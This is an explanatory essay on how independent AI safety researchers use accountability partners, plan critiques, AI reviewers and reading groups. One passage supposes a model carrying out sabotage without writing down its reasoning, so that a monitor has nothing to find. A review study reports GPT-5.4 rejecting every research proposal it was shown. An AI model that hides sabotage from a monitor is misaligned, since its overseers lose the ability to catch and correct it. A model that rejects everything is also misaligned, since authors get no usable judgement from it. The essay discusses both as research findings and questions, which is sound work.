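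Imposed deadlines may have failed because students often started shortly before each one. The task was easy to get wrong, and the software indicated that a list contained a mistake without showing where, so students who had started late ran out of time to fix it. Meanwhile, students with only the final deadline kept completing lists. Bisin and Hyndman think students overestimated both their ability to do the task and their willingness to try again after failing. A student who gave up on one list rarely attempted the next.

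Some students seemed not to need deadlines. Bisin and Hyndman used survey answers to estimate which students were likely to put off unpleasant work. These students finished later than the others when they had one list, but not when they had three, perhaps because repeated tasks prompted them to manage themselves. Regular check-ins might have the same effect on a researcher, but the experiment didn't test this.

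Bisin and Hyndman also reanalysed Ariely and Wertenbroch's data. In the classroom study, they found no significant benefit on the assignments that had different deadlines, although final course grades did differ.

The manuscript *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"* (2024) reports a direct replication of the proofreading study with 120 participants, twice as many as in the original, and doubled payments. Deadlines made no detectable difference to the number of errors people found, how late they were or how much they earned. Everyone in the original data had handed in all three texts, but in the replication 51 of the 120 participants never handed in the first, and 19 of those never logged in.

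The replicators found other puzzles in the original data. People who reported spending longer on a text should find more errors in it, and in the replication they did. The original data showed no such relationship once the replicators controlled for which deadlines people faced. *Psychological Science*, which had published the original study, also published the *Replication* (2026). The replicators left their names off the 2024 manuscript for review, but they refer to Bisin and Hyndman's argument as their own. The replication is therefore probably a second result from Bisin and Hyndman, and a test by another team would still be useful.

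None of these experiments closely resembles an accountability group. The participants had no personal interest in the tasks, and nobody asked them midweek how the work was going. An independent researcher who misses a deadline agreed with a partner can also keep working, unlike the students who lost their payment. Still, the results weaken the idea that a deadline is useful in itself. If check-ins get more work done, it is more likely because people report their progress, are asked about it or get help.

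Researchers can still learn from the students, who started late, hit a mistake and had no time left to fix it. The first deadline for a new experiment should therefore be for a rough attempt, well before the result is due. In the worked example, running five sentence pairs by Tuesday would probably have exposed the token problem before the full run. A partner who hears about a failed attempt on Tuesday can also encourage the researcher to try again, which may help more than a stricter deadline on Friday.

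### When the plan is wrong

A commenter on the AI Safety Accountability Programme's announcement thought its approach addressed the wrong problem. Having watched people learn software development, the commenter believed that newcomers mostly lack early feedback, which they have to share early drafts to get. Accountability usually means promising to do something, and people may keep the promise even when it feels wrong to them or when an outside observer could easily have told them they were heading in the wrong direction.

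A serious objection to check-ins is that they can push researchers to finish work that is no longer worth doing, and more specific goals make this worse. A researcher with a vague goal can drop a bad project without anyone noticing, but one who has promised 200 sentence pairs by Friday may finish them even if she read a paper on Wednesday that had already answered the question. The experiments on monitoring don't address this problem because they didn't test whether the goals were worth pursuing. Lowering high blood pressure is worthwhile, but many research plans are not, and researchers often find this out partway through.

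A goal that people can drop whenever they have doubts doesn't help them finish their work. People can also doubt a goal for bad reasons. *You have to let go sometimes*, a review of research on giving up goals, describes findings that people doubted a goal more when they were progressing more slowly than usual or than other people. Group check-ins let researchers compare their progress, so a slow week could make someone want to abandon a good project.

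Partners can deal with both problems by agreeing in advance on how goals may change:

- Anyone may change a goal before it falls due, by writing to the partner with something they have learned since setting it.
- The same message sets a new goal, and the old one goes into the record as "dropped".
- After the date has passed, the goal counts as missed, and the partners record that before they discuss the plan.
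- If someone drops or misses two goals in a row on the same project, the next goal is to show the plan to a person who hasn't worked on it.

Requiring researchers to have learned something before they drop a goal helps prevent them from stopping just because they're in a bad mood. "Someone published this result in March" is a reason to stop, but "it's going slowly" may become one only after the researcher has found out why. Recording a goal as "dropped" rather than "missed" means that nobody has to pretend to have failed, or waste two days to avoid a miss. The last part is there because repeated trouble can come from a lack of effort or from a bad plan, and it's hard for the researcher to tell which. No trial has tested these rules, and two partners could reasonably choose three goals instead of two.

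In the worked example, the researcher who finds on Wednesday that a paper has already answered her question writes to her partner that day. She drops the 200 pairs and will instead write half a page by Friday on what the paper leaves open and whether any of it is worth a month, so she still has something to show at the check-in.

Partners can also address the commenter's concern more directly by making early feedback the goal. "Send a two-page draft to three people by the 14th" is as easy to check as any experiment, and it puts the work in front of outsiders while the plan is still easy to change. Jordan's four-week format does something similar by requiring members to write down an answer almost at once and letting them switch sides later. The draft still needs a reader who can recognise a bad plan, and a partner chosen for turning up every Friday may not be able to do that.

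## How do peers critique a research plan?

Before peers can criticise a plan, the author has to write it down clearly enough to expose its weak points. The doctoral student who described the default path of independent projects recommended a short project document, which lets readers check whether the steps could reach the goal and whether the author has missed an important paper. He expected senior readers to be busy and give only a quick verdict. Peers often have more time, so they can go through the document line by line.

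Wayne Booth and colleagues suggest a quicker test in *The Craft of Research*, a handbook for people writing papers and theses. Each member of a writing group summarises their project in a sentence that begins "I'm working on X because I want to find out Y" and ends with what this would help people understand. A researcher who can only say "I'm working on deception in language models" has a topic but not yet a question. If they can state the question but not what answering it would help people understand, it may not matter to anyone else.

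As projects advance, members expand the sentence into a short summary with their question, best guess at the answer and the evidence they expect to use. The rest of the group tries to predict how eventual readers will react, for example whether they will trust the evidence or have other evidence in mind. Booth and colleagues recommend groups of four or five, though they think most writers benefit mainly from the discipline of having to report to others.

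### Richard Möhn's writing group

Möhn was an independent alignment researcher in Kagoshima, Japan, far from others in the field. In 2019 he reproduced the handbook's advice in an open invitation to one to three other junior researchers. He wanted each member to have 15 minutes on a weekly call to discuss the state of their work and get comments on outlines and drafts. He expected to change the format as the group learned what worked.

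The Remote AI Alignment Writing Group began that October. By the time only two members were left, their meetings consisted of spoken explanations. These take less preparation than written reviews, which suits a 15-minute slot. But listeners can only question what the speaker chooses to explain, and fluent speech can obscure a gap that would be obvious on paper.

The group ended sometime in 2020. That March, Möhn (2020) announced in *I'm leaving AI alignment* that he was giving up after four years. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had funded him for nine months, but two funds then rejected his applications. Möhn thought his results hadn't been good enough to keep Christiano's support, and that he hadn't built relationships with people who could have vouched for him to the funds. Even after months of self-study, he also knew less about mathematics, machine learning and research methods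 than most young researchers in the field.

He mentions the writing group only in a list of his activities and doesn't say how useful its criticism was. He could tell whether the software he wrote worked, but he always doubted whether his research was useful. He wanted more feedback and thought it could fix this, but getting it would have required time and relationships.

Möhn later added that he had jumped between areas and started from scratch each time. Readers who see one plan at a time can easily miss this problem, because each plan may look reasonable. A group could ask authors to add a line about what they are carrying over from their last project.

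### A worked critique

Suppose a member of a peer group circulates this plan:

> Language models often agree with users who are wrong. I want to find out whether an instruction can make a model more honest. I will write 100 factual questions and add to each a sentence in which the user states a wrong answer. Every prompt will begin with an instruction to be honest even if the user is mistaken. I will run the prompts on a small open model and count how often it agrees with the user. I will try different wordings of the instruction until one works, then publish the results.

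Three peers read it: a philosophy graduate, a physics student and a former web developer.

The philosophy graduate points out that the plan is meant to study honesty but measures agreement. If the model doesn't know the answer and relies on a user who is wrong, it will be wrong without being dishonest. The author has to decide whether to make a claim about honesty or about agreement.

The physics student asks what the count would mean. If the model agrees with the user on 30 of the 100 questions, nobody can tell whether the instruction helped, because the plan has no baseline. The author should run the same questions without the instruction. Running them without the user's wrong answer would also help, by showing which ones the model can answer correctly by itself.

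The web developer has tested many versions of a web page and seen the "winner" do no better than the others after launch. He objects to trying wordings "until one works" because the plan has no rule for stopping. If no wording works, the author could go on for months. A useless wording could also look effective by luck. If each has a 5% chance of doing so and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of ten useless wordings looks effective is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

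The peers could find all three faults without knowing much about alignment, by reading carefully and checking one part of the plan against another.

The plan has two other faults that take experience to recognise. Suppose two papers have already measured the effect of such instructions on a dozen models. A researcher in the area would know about them. A peer might find them in an hour, but only by searching for "sycophancy", the field's name for this behaviour and a term the plan doesn't use. Even then, the peer might not know whether the papers settle the question or leave something worth testing.

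The result would also change nobody's mind. If the instruction works on a small model, developers of large models will still want to test it on their own models, which they can do in an afternoon. If the instruction fails, they will probably blame the small model. Any peer can ask who would act differently after seeing the result, but judging the answer requires knowing what people in the field already believe.

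After the discussion, the author might write: "I'm working on instructions against sycophancy because I want to find out whether they still work when the user argues for the wrong answer, so that developers know whether to rely on them." The author first asks the model a large set of questions without any user opinion and keeps 240 that it answers correctly. The author uses 40 of these to choose among five wordings of the instruction, and the other 200 to compare the chosen wording with no instruction. If the difference is below ten percentage points, the author publishes that result and stops. With 200 questions in each condition, chance would rarely produce a difference of ten points or more. Someone with experience should still check whether the new research question is worth asking.

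The peers should also ask why the author chose ten points. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had AI agents propose small experiments and set a threshold for each before it ran. Four proposals tested whether a model's own errors harm its text generation more than random errors of the same size. Three required a difference of five percentage points and passed, while the fourth required eight and failed. All three AI reviewers read all four results as support for the idea. A threshold stops authors from changing the standard after they see the results, but missing it doesn't necessarily mean the idea was wrong.

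Peers can also disagree about whether something is a fault. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took descriptions of published machine learning experiments and changed a few words in each to plant a flaw. The most common kind, about a fifth of them, was a confounded comparison, in which something else changes along with the thing under test. People with graduate training then compared 210 altered designs with the originals. Even after learning which flaw to look for, they didn't accept 44 of the alterations as clear flaws. In most of those cases, they agreed that the method had changed but not that it was clearly worse. The sample over-represented difficult cases, so ordinary plans may cause less disagreement.

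A critic can help by naming the conclusion that a fault would undermine. For example, "You won't be able to say the instruction worked, because you aren't planning to run the questions without it" gives the author a reason to change the plan, while "I'd use a bigger model" may only be a preference.

### What critics get out of it

Reviewing takes time away from one's own research, so people are more likely to keep doing it if they learn something. Möhn thought his group's meetings made members better at following technical explanations, coming up with questions about them, and explaining their own work, though he wrote this while recruiting new members.

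One plausible benefit of critiquing plans is practice. A researcher may write only two or three plans a year, but someone in a group of four can read several times as many. The physics student who noticed the missing baseline may check for one in his own next plan. He may also fail to, because gaps are easier to see in someone else's work. Ebadian and colleagues point out that in AI models, the abilities to recognise flawed work and to produce sound work don't always go together.

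People who aren't researchers can ask useful questions. Carson Jones, who had done operations work for four years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies alignment, offered alignment researchers free "debugging-style conversations" about how to become more effective. Researchers had told Jones that they spent less time improving their skills than they thought they should, and that they found it difficult or unpleasant. Jones intended mostly to ask questions that would help them work out their own plans, and occasionally to make suggestions. A number of researchers reported that the conversations were productive, but the only source for this is Jones's own post, which was meant to attract more participants.

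This approach suits problems the researcher can solve once someone asks the right question, but it can't supply a fact that neither person knows, such as the existence of the two sycophancy papers.

### Why peers are too kind

A polite response with no real objections, like the one the software engineer got to his work on optimisation, can leave a researcher working on a weak project for months.

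Peers have good reasons to be polite. The author may review the critic's plan next week, and a group of three may not survive if one member feels humiliated. A critic who suspects that a project is pointless risks an awkward conversation by saying so, while staying silent mostly harms the author. Inexperience makes criticism even less likely, because a beginner who can't make sense of a plan may assume they have missed something and say nothing.

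Writing comments before the discussion reduces some of the pressure to agree. Each reader gets the plan a day or two in advance and comments without seeing anyone else's remarks. If the group starts by talking instead, the first speaker may set the tone, and someone with a serious doubt may drop it after hearing two people praise the idea. Readers also have to judge the plan as written, before the author can fill the gaps aloud. It helps to ask them for the fault most likely to make the result useless, because a request for "any thoughts" can produce a page of remarks about wording.

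Authors can also ask for comments on particular parts, as *Join my AI Safety Writing Group* invites its members to do. This makes reviewing less daunting, but it also lets authors avoid comments on the part they are least sure about. The sycophancy plan's author, for example, might have asked only for help with the 100 questions. Authors should therefore always ask for comments on the whole plan as well.

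A group can also assign one member to argue against the project, and rotate the role. The critic no longer has to decide whether it would be rude to object, and the author knows that the objections aren't a sign of hostility. But the author can dismiss them as part of the role, and a critic who has to find something wrong may invent a problem. To limit this, the critic can finish by saying which objections they actually believe and which would make them abandon the project if it were theirs.

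The group can run a premortem, in which everyone, including the plan's author, imagines that six months have passed and the project has produced nothing useful, then spends five minutes writing down why. Because the failure is assumed, nobody has to predict it or accuse the author of planning badly. For a plan to study sycophancy, someone might write "the model didn't know most of the answers" or "we found out in month four that someone had already done it". The second answer may be wrong, but it gives the group a reason to search for earlier work before the project starts.

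These procedures should help most with doubts that people already have but don't mention. They help much less with faults that nobody in the group can recognise. They also take time, so a group that gives each member 15 minutes might use the full set only when someone is about to start a project that will last several months.

### AI models as critics

Researchers can now ask an AI model for criticism at any hour, without worrying about offending a peer or having to review a plan in return. In the largest randomised tests so far, which used finished papers rather than research plans, models were somewhat useful as assistants.

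Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, ran one of these tests at ICLR 2025, a large machine learning conference. They randomly selected about half of nearly 45,000 reviews for optional feedback from a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5. The system looked for vague criticism, questions the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. For example, one reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of open models. The system pointed out that the paper seemed to include Llama results, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about a newer version of Llama with a particular dataset.

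Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% updated their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two researchers compared 100 pairs of original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Those pairs came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, so they show the system at its best. Papers in the feedback group were not significantly more likely to be accepted.

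Thakkar and colleagues designed the system to improve existing criticisms rather than add new ones. A peer group could use a model the same way. If a member writes "the evaluation seems weak", the model can prompt them to name the missing comparison and explain why it matters. The member remains responsible for the criticism.

Researchers can also get criticism of their work directly from AI models. In a 2024 experiment, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026, *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*) took 31,000 preprints (papers made public before formal review) and emailed AI feedback on about half of them to their authors. Over the next month, the emails led to about one extra revision for every 200 papers, a 12.55% increase on a very low base. The increase was statistically significant among early-career authors and those with less-cited work, but not among more established authors. This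 is encouraging for independent researchers, who often have few people to ask. However, a revision isn't necessarily an improvement, and the control group received no email, so some authors may have revised simply because the email reminded them of their paper.

Anyone who critiques a research plan has to judge the work before there are any results. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu et al., 2026) tested how well 12 AI models do this, using 1,099 proposals reconstructed from ICLR submissions with the results removed. Ho and colleagues classed the proposals as strong or weak by the soundness scores that ICLR reviewers had given the papers. On average, the models approved 92% of the strong proposals but also 74% of the weak ones. The reviewers had seen the results, which might have made the comparison unfair, so machine learning researchers also judged 327 of the proposals without seeing the results.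 The models still approved about 65% of the proposals that these researchers considered unsound.

Telling the models to be strict didn't solve the problem. When Ho and colleagues instructed them to reject any proposal that wasn't clearly strong, they approved only 20% of the weak proposals, but their approval rate for strong ones fell to 36%. One model, GPT-5.4, rejected every proposal. Human critics may behave differently, but a group that assigns someone to attack every plan should watch for excessive rejection, because an author learns nothing from a rejection if the critic rejects everything.

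Newer models are better at finding flaws. Ebadian and colleagues showed models an original design and its altered version, in both orders, and gave credit only if the model chose the original both times. Guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 43%, and the later Opus 5 scored 77.9%. These scores probably understate how well models do on ordinary flaws of this kind, because the test left out pairs that models had found easy, and human checks suggested that about 14% of the pairs had no clear flaw.

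But authors rarely have a sound version of their plan to put beside the flawed one. When Opus 5 rated each design separately, it scored the original higher only 68.8% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Models also gave bad reasons for choosing flawed designs, such as treating extra detail as a sign of rigour or accepting a method because it was common practice. One model identified an information leak in an experiment but preferred that design because it disclosed the leak. A confident plan full of technical detail could impress an inexperienced peer in the same way.

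On a harder subset of the pairs, two models did much better when the researchers told them that one design had a flaw and what kind it was. A model would therefore probably give more useful answers to "What else changes between the two conditions?" or "Could the author get this result even if the claim were false?" than to "Is this a good plan?" An author who is considering a change can also show the model both versions, then swap their order and ask again. Peers could use the same questions, although what helps a model may not help people equally.

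Choosing between sound experiments is a separate problem. Kanke gave six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, seven recent papers on language processing and asked for small follow-up experiments. Other AI agents attempted all 415 proposals, and AI judges rated 194 of them sound, valuable and new. The models also ranked their own proposals, and their top choices matched the judges' favourites more often than expected by chance. But there was no evidence that these choices were better than the first experiment each model wrote down. Adding a second proposer and a critic raised the cost without clearly improving the proposals. Because the judges were also AI models, experienced researchers might disagree with even the favourable results.

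Kanke's results suggest that models can help identify obvious ideas, a use that requires no research taste. About 44% of the proposals appeared on lists of obvious next steps that models had written after reading only the original paper. An author can ask several models for such a list before starting. If the planned experiment is near the top, other people may already be running it, and the author should search again for existing work or think about what they could add.

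Some products aim to go beyond one-off criticism. In *METIS*, Kumar, Trehan and Chopra (2026) built an AI mentor to take undergraduates without research mentors from an idea to a paper. AI judges preferred its answers to those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 71% of comparisons, and to those of GPT-5 in 54%. These figures don't measure whether students did better research.

For now, it makes sense to have people check a model's comments before acting on them. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 354 undergraduates in which the people giving feedback could check and adapt AI suggestions. Students who received this feedback revised their essays better than students whose feedback was written without AI. Peers have less expertise than instructors, and a research plan is not a course essay, but a group could divide the work in a similar way. The author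 could first get a model's comments on the plan and fix the obvious gaps. The peers could then write their own comments before reading the model's, so that its approval doesn't give them another reason to be lenient.

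## What do online reading and research groups offer?

Many newcomers are still finding out what others have tried, so they haven't yet written a research plan to bring to a critique group. In the meantime, they can join an online reading group. A few of these groups go on to do research together.

The groups differ mainly in what their members produce. Some meet to understand a particular text, and anyone can miss a week without falling behind. Others work through a curriculum in which later readings build on earlier ones. Joint research groups try to find out something new, and their members depend on each other to finish.

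### Understanding a text

The AISafety.com Reading Group has probably met since before February 2017. In a forum notice titled *AI Safety Reading Group*, the host of what appears to be the same group invited people to its next weekly meeting, on Wednesday 1 February, and linked to a list of what members had already read. The weekday and date place the meeting in 2017.

A meeting begins with small talk and introductions. The host then summarises an article, everyone discusses it, and they choose the next one together. The summary took about 20 minutes according to an older description, *AISafety.com Reading Group*, and about half an hour according to *AISafety.com Reading Group session 328*. In 2017, the host also published slides beforehand so that people could come without having read the article. This format requires a lot of preparation from the host.

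Members sometimes share that work. For session 328, the host and a member called Petr prepared a joint presentation on a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Petr had written a long critique, and the two still disagreed after working to understand each other's views. The previous meeting, *AISafety.com Reading Group session 327*, covered someone else's review of the same book. People can skip criticism when they read alone, but that is harder when a critic is presenting.

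The group still seems to be active. Its announcements are for a meeting every Thursday evening in a virtual meeting space, but the host wrote in 2021 that meetings had become fortnightly, and *In-person AI safety communities* also lists them as fortnightly.

Members can also question researchers they might never otherwise meet. Another notice, also called *AI Safety Reading Group*, names Paul Christiano and Eric Drexler among the guests. Drexler asked the host not to put the recording of his session online, so people who had missed it had to rely on a participant's memory. As the participant remembered it, the host asked about AI systems built as tools and those that act as agents, and treated this as a contrast between distributed and centralised processing. Drexler replied that these were different contrasts, then discussed only the second. The participant thought Drexler and the host had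 misunderstood each other and that the original question went unanswered. The host had prepared most of the questions in advance, so preparation alone doesn't prevent such misunderstandings, and somebody also has to notice them and ask again.

Other groups ask members to present. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work in AI safety, sponsors a group on evaluations, which test what AI systems can do and how they behave. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Evals* sets out the format, in which someone presents a paper for up to 20 minutes and the group discusses it for 40. Volunteers run the group independently, and anyone can suggest a paper or offer to present one. *BlueDot Evals Reading Group* lists a session on 27 October 2026 with an author presenting a paper that came out in mid-September. In July, according to *AI Safety Evals Reading Group*, members spent one unrecorded meeting in small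 groups comparing what each was reading. Someone working alone would struggle to keep up with new papers at that pace, and a volunteer who presents one has to understand it well enough to take questions.

One way to deal with people who haven't done the reading is to read during the meeting. A student group at the University of California, Davis, which was recruiting its first members in autumn 2025, planned to do this with essays by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Members would meet for an hour every two weeks, read or reread the text for the first half and discuss it for the second. This keeps the text fresh in everyone's mind, but it halves the time for discussion and rules out long texts, since half an hour is enough for only 7,500 words at 250 words a minute.

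Participants in the online *AI Safety Philosophy Reading Group* spend up to three hours preparing for a 90-minute discussion in a group of six or seven, with a facilitator. The readings approach the same question from different perspectives, and some disagree outright. It would be hard to fit several of these texts into half an hour of silent reading.

### Working through a curriculum

An open reading group has trouble serving beginners and experts at once. In Cambridge, England, a weekly discussion group was once the only regular local activity for people interested in AI safety. Newcomers without the background tended to leave, and people who knew the subject well learned little. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, offered to write a curriculum, and a local organisation, EA Cambridge, used it to run a course that became known as AGI Safety Fundamentals. (AGI stands for artificial general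 intelligence, roughly an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people can.)

The summer 2021 round had 168 participants and 28 facilitators. After an introduction to machine learning, participants met for 90 minutes a week over seven weeks in cohorts of about five, each with a facilitator. The organisers grouped people with similar technical knowledge. The set reading took about two hours a week, and participants reported spending 4.8 hours a week on the course in total.

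About 71% of participants attended at least three-quarters of the discussions. The organiser listed accountability among the main benefits, because many people said the weekly discussion got them to do the reading. The course also included exercises, but many participants didn't do them or didn't find them useful. Facilitators hadn't asked about the exercises in the discussions, so participants felt no need to complete them.

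That contrast is useful evidence because the same people faced both kinds of task, but some may have skipped the exercises because they take a different sort of effort from reading. The participants' overall ratings are weaker evidence. Most respondents said the course was two to ten times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with the time, but only 83 of the 168 filled in the form, and people who had lost interest were probably less likely to do so.

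The facilitators weren't senior researchers. The organiser roughly classified 24 of the 28 as having neither a doctorate in machine learning nor professional standing in the field, and 11 of those as being at about the level of a computer science undergraduate. All had read about AI safety before. Near-peers can apparently lead a discussion of set readings, at least when an expert has chosen the readings.

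This format takes a lot of organising. During the course, much of the administrative work went into supporting the facilitators and finding another cohort for people who had missed their session. Two smaller schemes were meant to provide some of the benefits with less work.

Eric K's 2022 study group was meant to take members through the textbooks that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recommends. He was following Soares's advice to find a partner, and wanted a commitment device to keep him reading. Members would read alone, ask each other questions when they got stuck, and meet once a month to discuss the book. They would also report their progress twice a day, so everyone would soon know if someone had stopped reading. But a member who misunderstood a chapter without realising it could report steady progress for weeks before the monthly discussion exposed the mistake.

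A student group at Columbia University met for three hours each week to read about a topic and discuss it. The organisers had no room for outsiders, so Rohan Subramani invited people elsewhere to follow along using the group's public notes. He suggested that they spend three hours a week on whichever readings interested them, and leave a comment if they wanted to form their own group. The notes would save them time choosing readings and give them an "external anchor" to keep up with. Subramani admitted that a programme with organisers dedicated to outside participants would probably be better. Someone following the notes alone could stop without anyone noticing, so the suggestion to form a group may have been the most valuable part of the offer.

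Organisers can also leave out homework. In MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), participants meet in small sections for eight weeks, with no assigned work between meetings. This makes the course easier to fit around a degree or a job, but participants cover less than they would with several extra hours of reading a week.

### From reading to research

People who finish a curriculum know more about the field but may not have tried to contribute to it, so the 2021 course ended with an optional project of about ten hours over four weeks. Participants who completed one often said they most valued having an environment and some accountability for doing their own research. Many wanted more time, more help from their cohort or from experts, or a collaborator. One wanted a 15-minute talk about the idea before starting, with comments on its scope.

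The organisers of the University of Cambridge's *Engineering Safe AI seminar group* hoped its weekly paper discussions would lead to new research collaborations. Members of such a group at least learn who asks good questions. But nobody has to propose a project, and the meetings continue even if nobody does.

In August 2020, Logan Riggs Smith launched the Solving Key Alignment Problems Group, which was meant to start with research, with one open hour a week. Members would work on a question alone against a timer, then discuss their answers. They would first spend 30 minutes mapping the whole alignment problem from first principles, leaving "black boxes" for the parts they couldn't yet explain and opening as many as possible. They would then spend ten minutes drawing the same map as pictures. In the second week they would vote on a topic to explore, and in the third they would review existing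 work on it. Smith expected to work between meetings, but nobody else had to, and nobody had to speak.

He published the first week's results in *Mapping Out Alignment* under his username, Elriggs. Five people, including Smith, set out their views. One divided the field by how well researchers would need to understand an AI system to align it. Another thought the group should focus on understanding the inner workings of language models, and argued with Smith about whether such models could do research. A third thought AI systems pursuing goals of their own would probably come before safer designs.

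The members didn't have enough time to discuss these views. For the following week, Smith proposed either spending five minutes on a list and the rest of the hour on discussion, or giving each member two minutes to explain the most important problem they could work on. He had planned to post every week, but this seems to be the only write-up the group published. It's a decent result for an hour's work, and it gave several members a written account of what they thought. But it contains five separate positions, and the group hadn't yet chosen a question to answer together.

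Thinking alone first has the same advantage as writing comments before a critique. The format's weakness was probably the lack of work between meetings. A literature review takes many hours, so it can't advance much in a weekly call, and if only the organiser works in between, it becomes the organiser's project and the other members just watch.

A group also needs a problem it can divide. Someone asked on a forum how to make conceptual progress with helpers who could program, search the web and notice when they were confused. The questioner noted that people can build a simple shooting game in parts, with one making the characters and another programming the movement. Writing a beautiful piano piece is harder to divide, because helpers without musical training would need more than ten hours of preparation, the questioner's limit, to become useful. Much early alignment research resembles the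 piano piece, since the hard part is deciding what to ask, though running an experiment is easier to share.

### Aether's first two weeks

Aether is an independent research group that studies the safety of AI agents built on language models. Its members began working together full-time in May 2025 and later published an account of their first two weeks. They spent most of that time reading, thinking up projects and trying quick experiments, and they also held several planning sessions.

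| Activity | Time | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the field's problems and mapping who works on them | 3 hours | A document that members seldom consult |
| Discussing how to do good research | 1.5 hours | A weekly hour for the group's most important uncertainties |
| Agreeing on a vision and goals for six months | About 3 hours | Measurable goals, with forecasts of how far the group would meet them |
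| Planning how to manage projects | 1 hour | Daily notes and written updates before weekly check-ins |

A group that met for an hour a week would need about two months for these sessions alone. Aether's members thought the time was well spent, mainly because it gave them shared reasons for choosing one project over another. For the same reason, they thought even the rarely used document was probably worth making.

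Each member has a chat channel for "lab notes" and agreed to post daily goals, progress and stray thoughts there. Before the weekly check-in, each writes a longer update so that the others can read it in advance and use the meeting to deal with problems. Members report that they kept up some of their planned practices but not all.

The hour on uncertainties is for finding untested assumptions behind the work, which a check-in on whether someone did the work can miss. Suppose a group is building a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage. The group's biggest uncertainty might be whether the model can carry out the sabotage without writing down its reasoning about it. If it can, the monitor may have nothing to find, so the group should test this before spending a month improving the monitor.

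Aether had more trouble choosing between projects. Its members found it hard to tell from argument alone which proposals would work, so they kept many open instead of picking one or two early, and planned to narrow the list through experiments. They later concluded that they had probably kept too many open for too long and run too few experiments to learn quickly.

The group's experiments took longer than members had expected. They set aside a full day in the first week for coding and ran into many problems with software packages and version control. They also underestimated how hard it would be to train language models with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Their way of choosing projects depended on quick results, which they couldn't yet produce.

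Keeping many projects open also slows each one down. If a researcher splits a five-day week evenly between five projects, an experiment that needs five days of work takes five weeks. Aether's members recorded their progress on proposals every few days and found this moderately useful, but nobody has to drop a project because of a record. Another group could set a date by which each proposal needs a first result, and then keep only two of them. It would sometimes drop a good idea, and Aether's members were still unsure how to balance choosing carefully against starting work.

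Aether's members were later happier with their progress, and published a method for monitoring a model's written reasoning. They also kept reading in a two-hour weekly group with MATS scholars, and tried pseudo-advising, in which people ask peers the questions they would ask an adviser. The group wrote this account itself, a few months in, and ended it by inviting people to collaborate. Others can use it for ideas to try, but it doesn't show whether Aether would have done worse without these practices.

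### What changes when the work is joint

Suppose four members of a reading group decide to run the sycophancy experiment from the worked critique. Ana prepares the questions, Ben writes the code, Chloe analyses the results and Dev drafts the paper. In the third week, Ana finds a job and stops replying.

If Ana had left the reading group, the others would have missed her comments and carried on. Now they can't run the experiment until somebody finishes the questions. They also have to decide whether they may use the ones she wrote, and whether Ben could publish a different paper with the same code. It's easier to agree on such things before anyone wants to leave. Aether's members discussed a small version of this problem when they asked whether anyone should be able to change the main copy of their shared code without review.

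Unequal effort becomes a source of conflict too. Nobody minds much if a member of the AISafety.com group hasn't read the article, because the host will summarise it. But if Dev and Ben are co-authors, and Dev works two hours a week while Ben works twenty, Ben may feel exploited, even if Dev only promised two. The group can give Dev a small task that nobody is waiting for, or make him a commenter instead of a co-author. Smith's rule that nobody owed any work between meetings avoided this conflict, but it meant that members couldn't rely on each other for anything.

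Then they have to divide the credit. Smith could attribute each map to the person who made it, and he took responsibility for any errors in his summaries. Credit for a joint experiment is harder to divide. Ben may have spent the most hours, while Ana's choice of questions made the result convincing. Credit matters especially to independent researchers who lack references. The four could agree early on what earns authorship and write down what each person does as they go, because people tend to remember differently who had an idea once it has worked.

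Even small projects may need money. A reading group can run on free software, and Ben may be able to test a small model on his own computer. Training larger models usually means renting processors, and somebody has to pay for them before the group knows whether the experiment will produce anything. A grant solves that problem, but the group then has to decide who holds the money and whether it pays for equipment or for people's time. If Ben gets a salary and Chloe doesn't, she may reasonably expect him to do more. Whoever signed the grant application also has to explain to the funder what happened, which gives that person a reason to tell the others what to do.

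### When a group becomes an organisation

A mutual support group helps its members with their own projects. If someone in an accountability group switches from interpretability to AI policy, she can report on her new goals the following week. In a joint project, she would have to leave or persuade the others to change direction.

A group becomes an organisation when its purpose no longer depends on what particular members want to work on. It may have a mission, shared funds and a way to decide who joins, and it could continue if a founder left. Registering as a charity or company makes this official, but the change can happen earlier.

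Aether was heading that way from the start. During the first two weeks, its members asked how it could become an "enduring" organisation, tried to write a mission in one sentence and looked for a neglected area it could fill. They considered what funders wanted to support. One goal was to build a track record that would help Aether get more funding for 2026, perhaps including one or two papers at a major machine learning conference. They had outside advisers. But they also set personal goals, and their daily notes and check-ins would have suited a group of people working on separate projects.

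A small organisation can keep its members roughly equal, and most of Aether's working practices require no boss. But equality is harder to maintain once some members can hire others, end a project or decide whose salary the next grant will cover. A researcher in that position may still want a check-in partner outside the organisation, because her colleagues have something to lose if she admits she doubts the project.

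## Why do some groups last while others stop?

Few peer groups grow into organisations. Most last only as long as people keep turning up, and usually nobody writes about it when a group stops. An exception is the AI Safety Accountability Programme, a chat group for people trying to enter the field, which Callum McDougall started in September 2022. He later explained why he thought it had mostly failed.

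### The AI Safety Accountability Programme

McDougall had spent part of that summer at MLAB, a machine learning bootcamp in Berkeley, where being around people who cared about AI safety had made him more motivated. In *Join ASAP (AI Safety Accountability Programme)*, he proposed recreating a weaker version of that environment on Slack. At least five people from the bootcamp had already told him they wanted to join.

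The group was for people who hoped to work in AI safety but didn't yet. McDougall thought it would particularly suit those who had a plan but lacked the motivation to carry it out, and those who couldn't commit to regular times. Members would give fortnightly updates on what they had read, built or applied for, and could join weekly video calls. He expected people to feel less accountable in a large group, so he planned to divide members into smaller groups for personal check-ins if more than about six joined.

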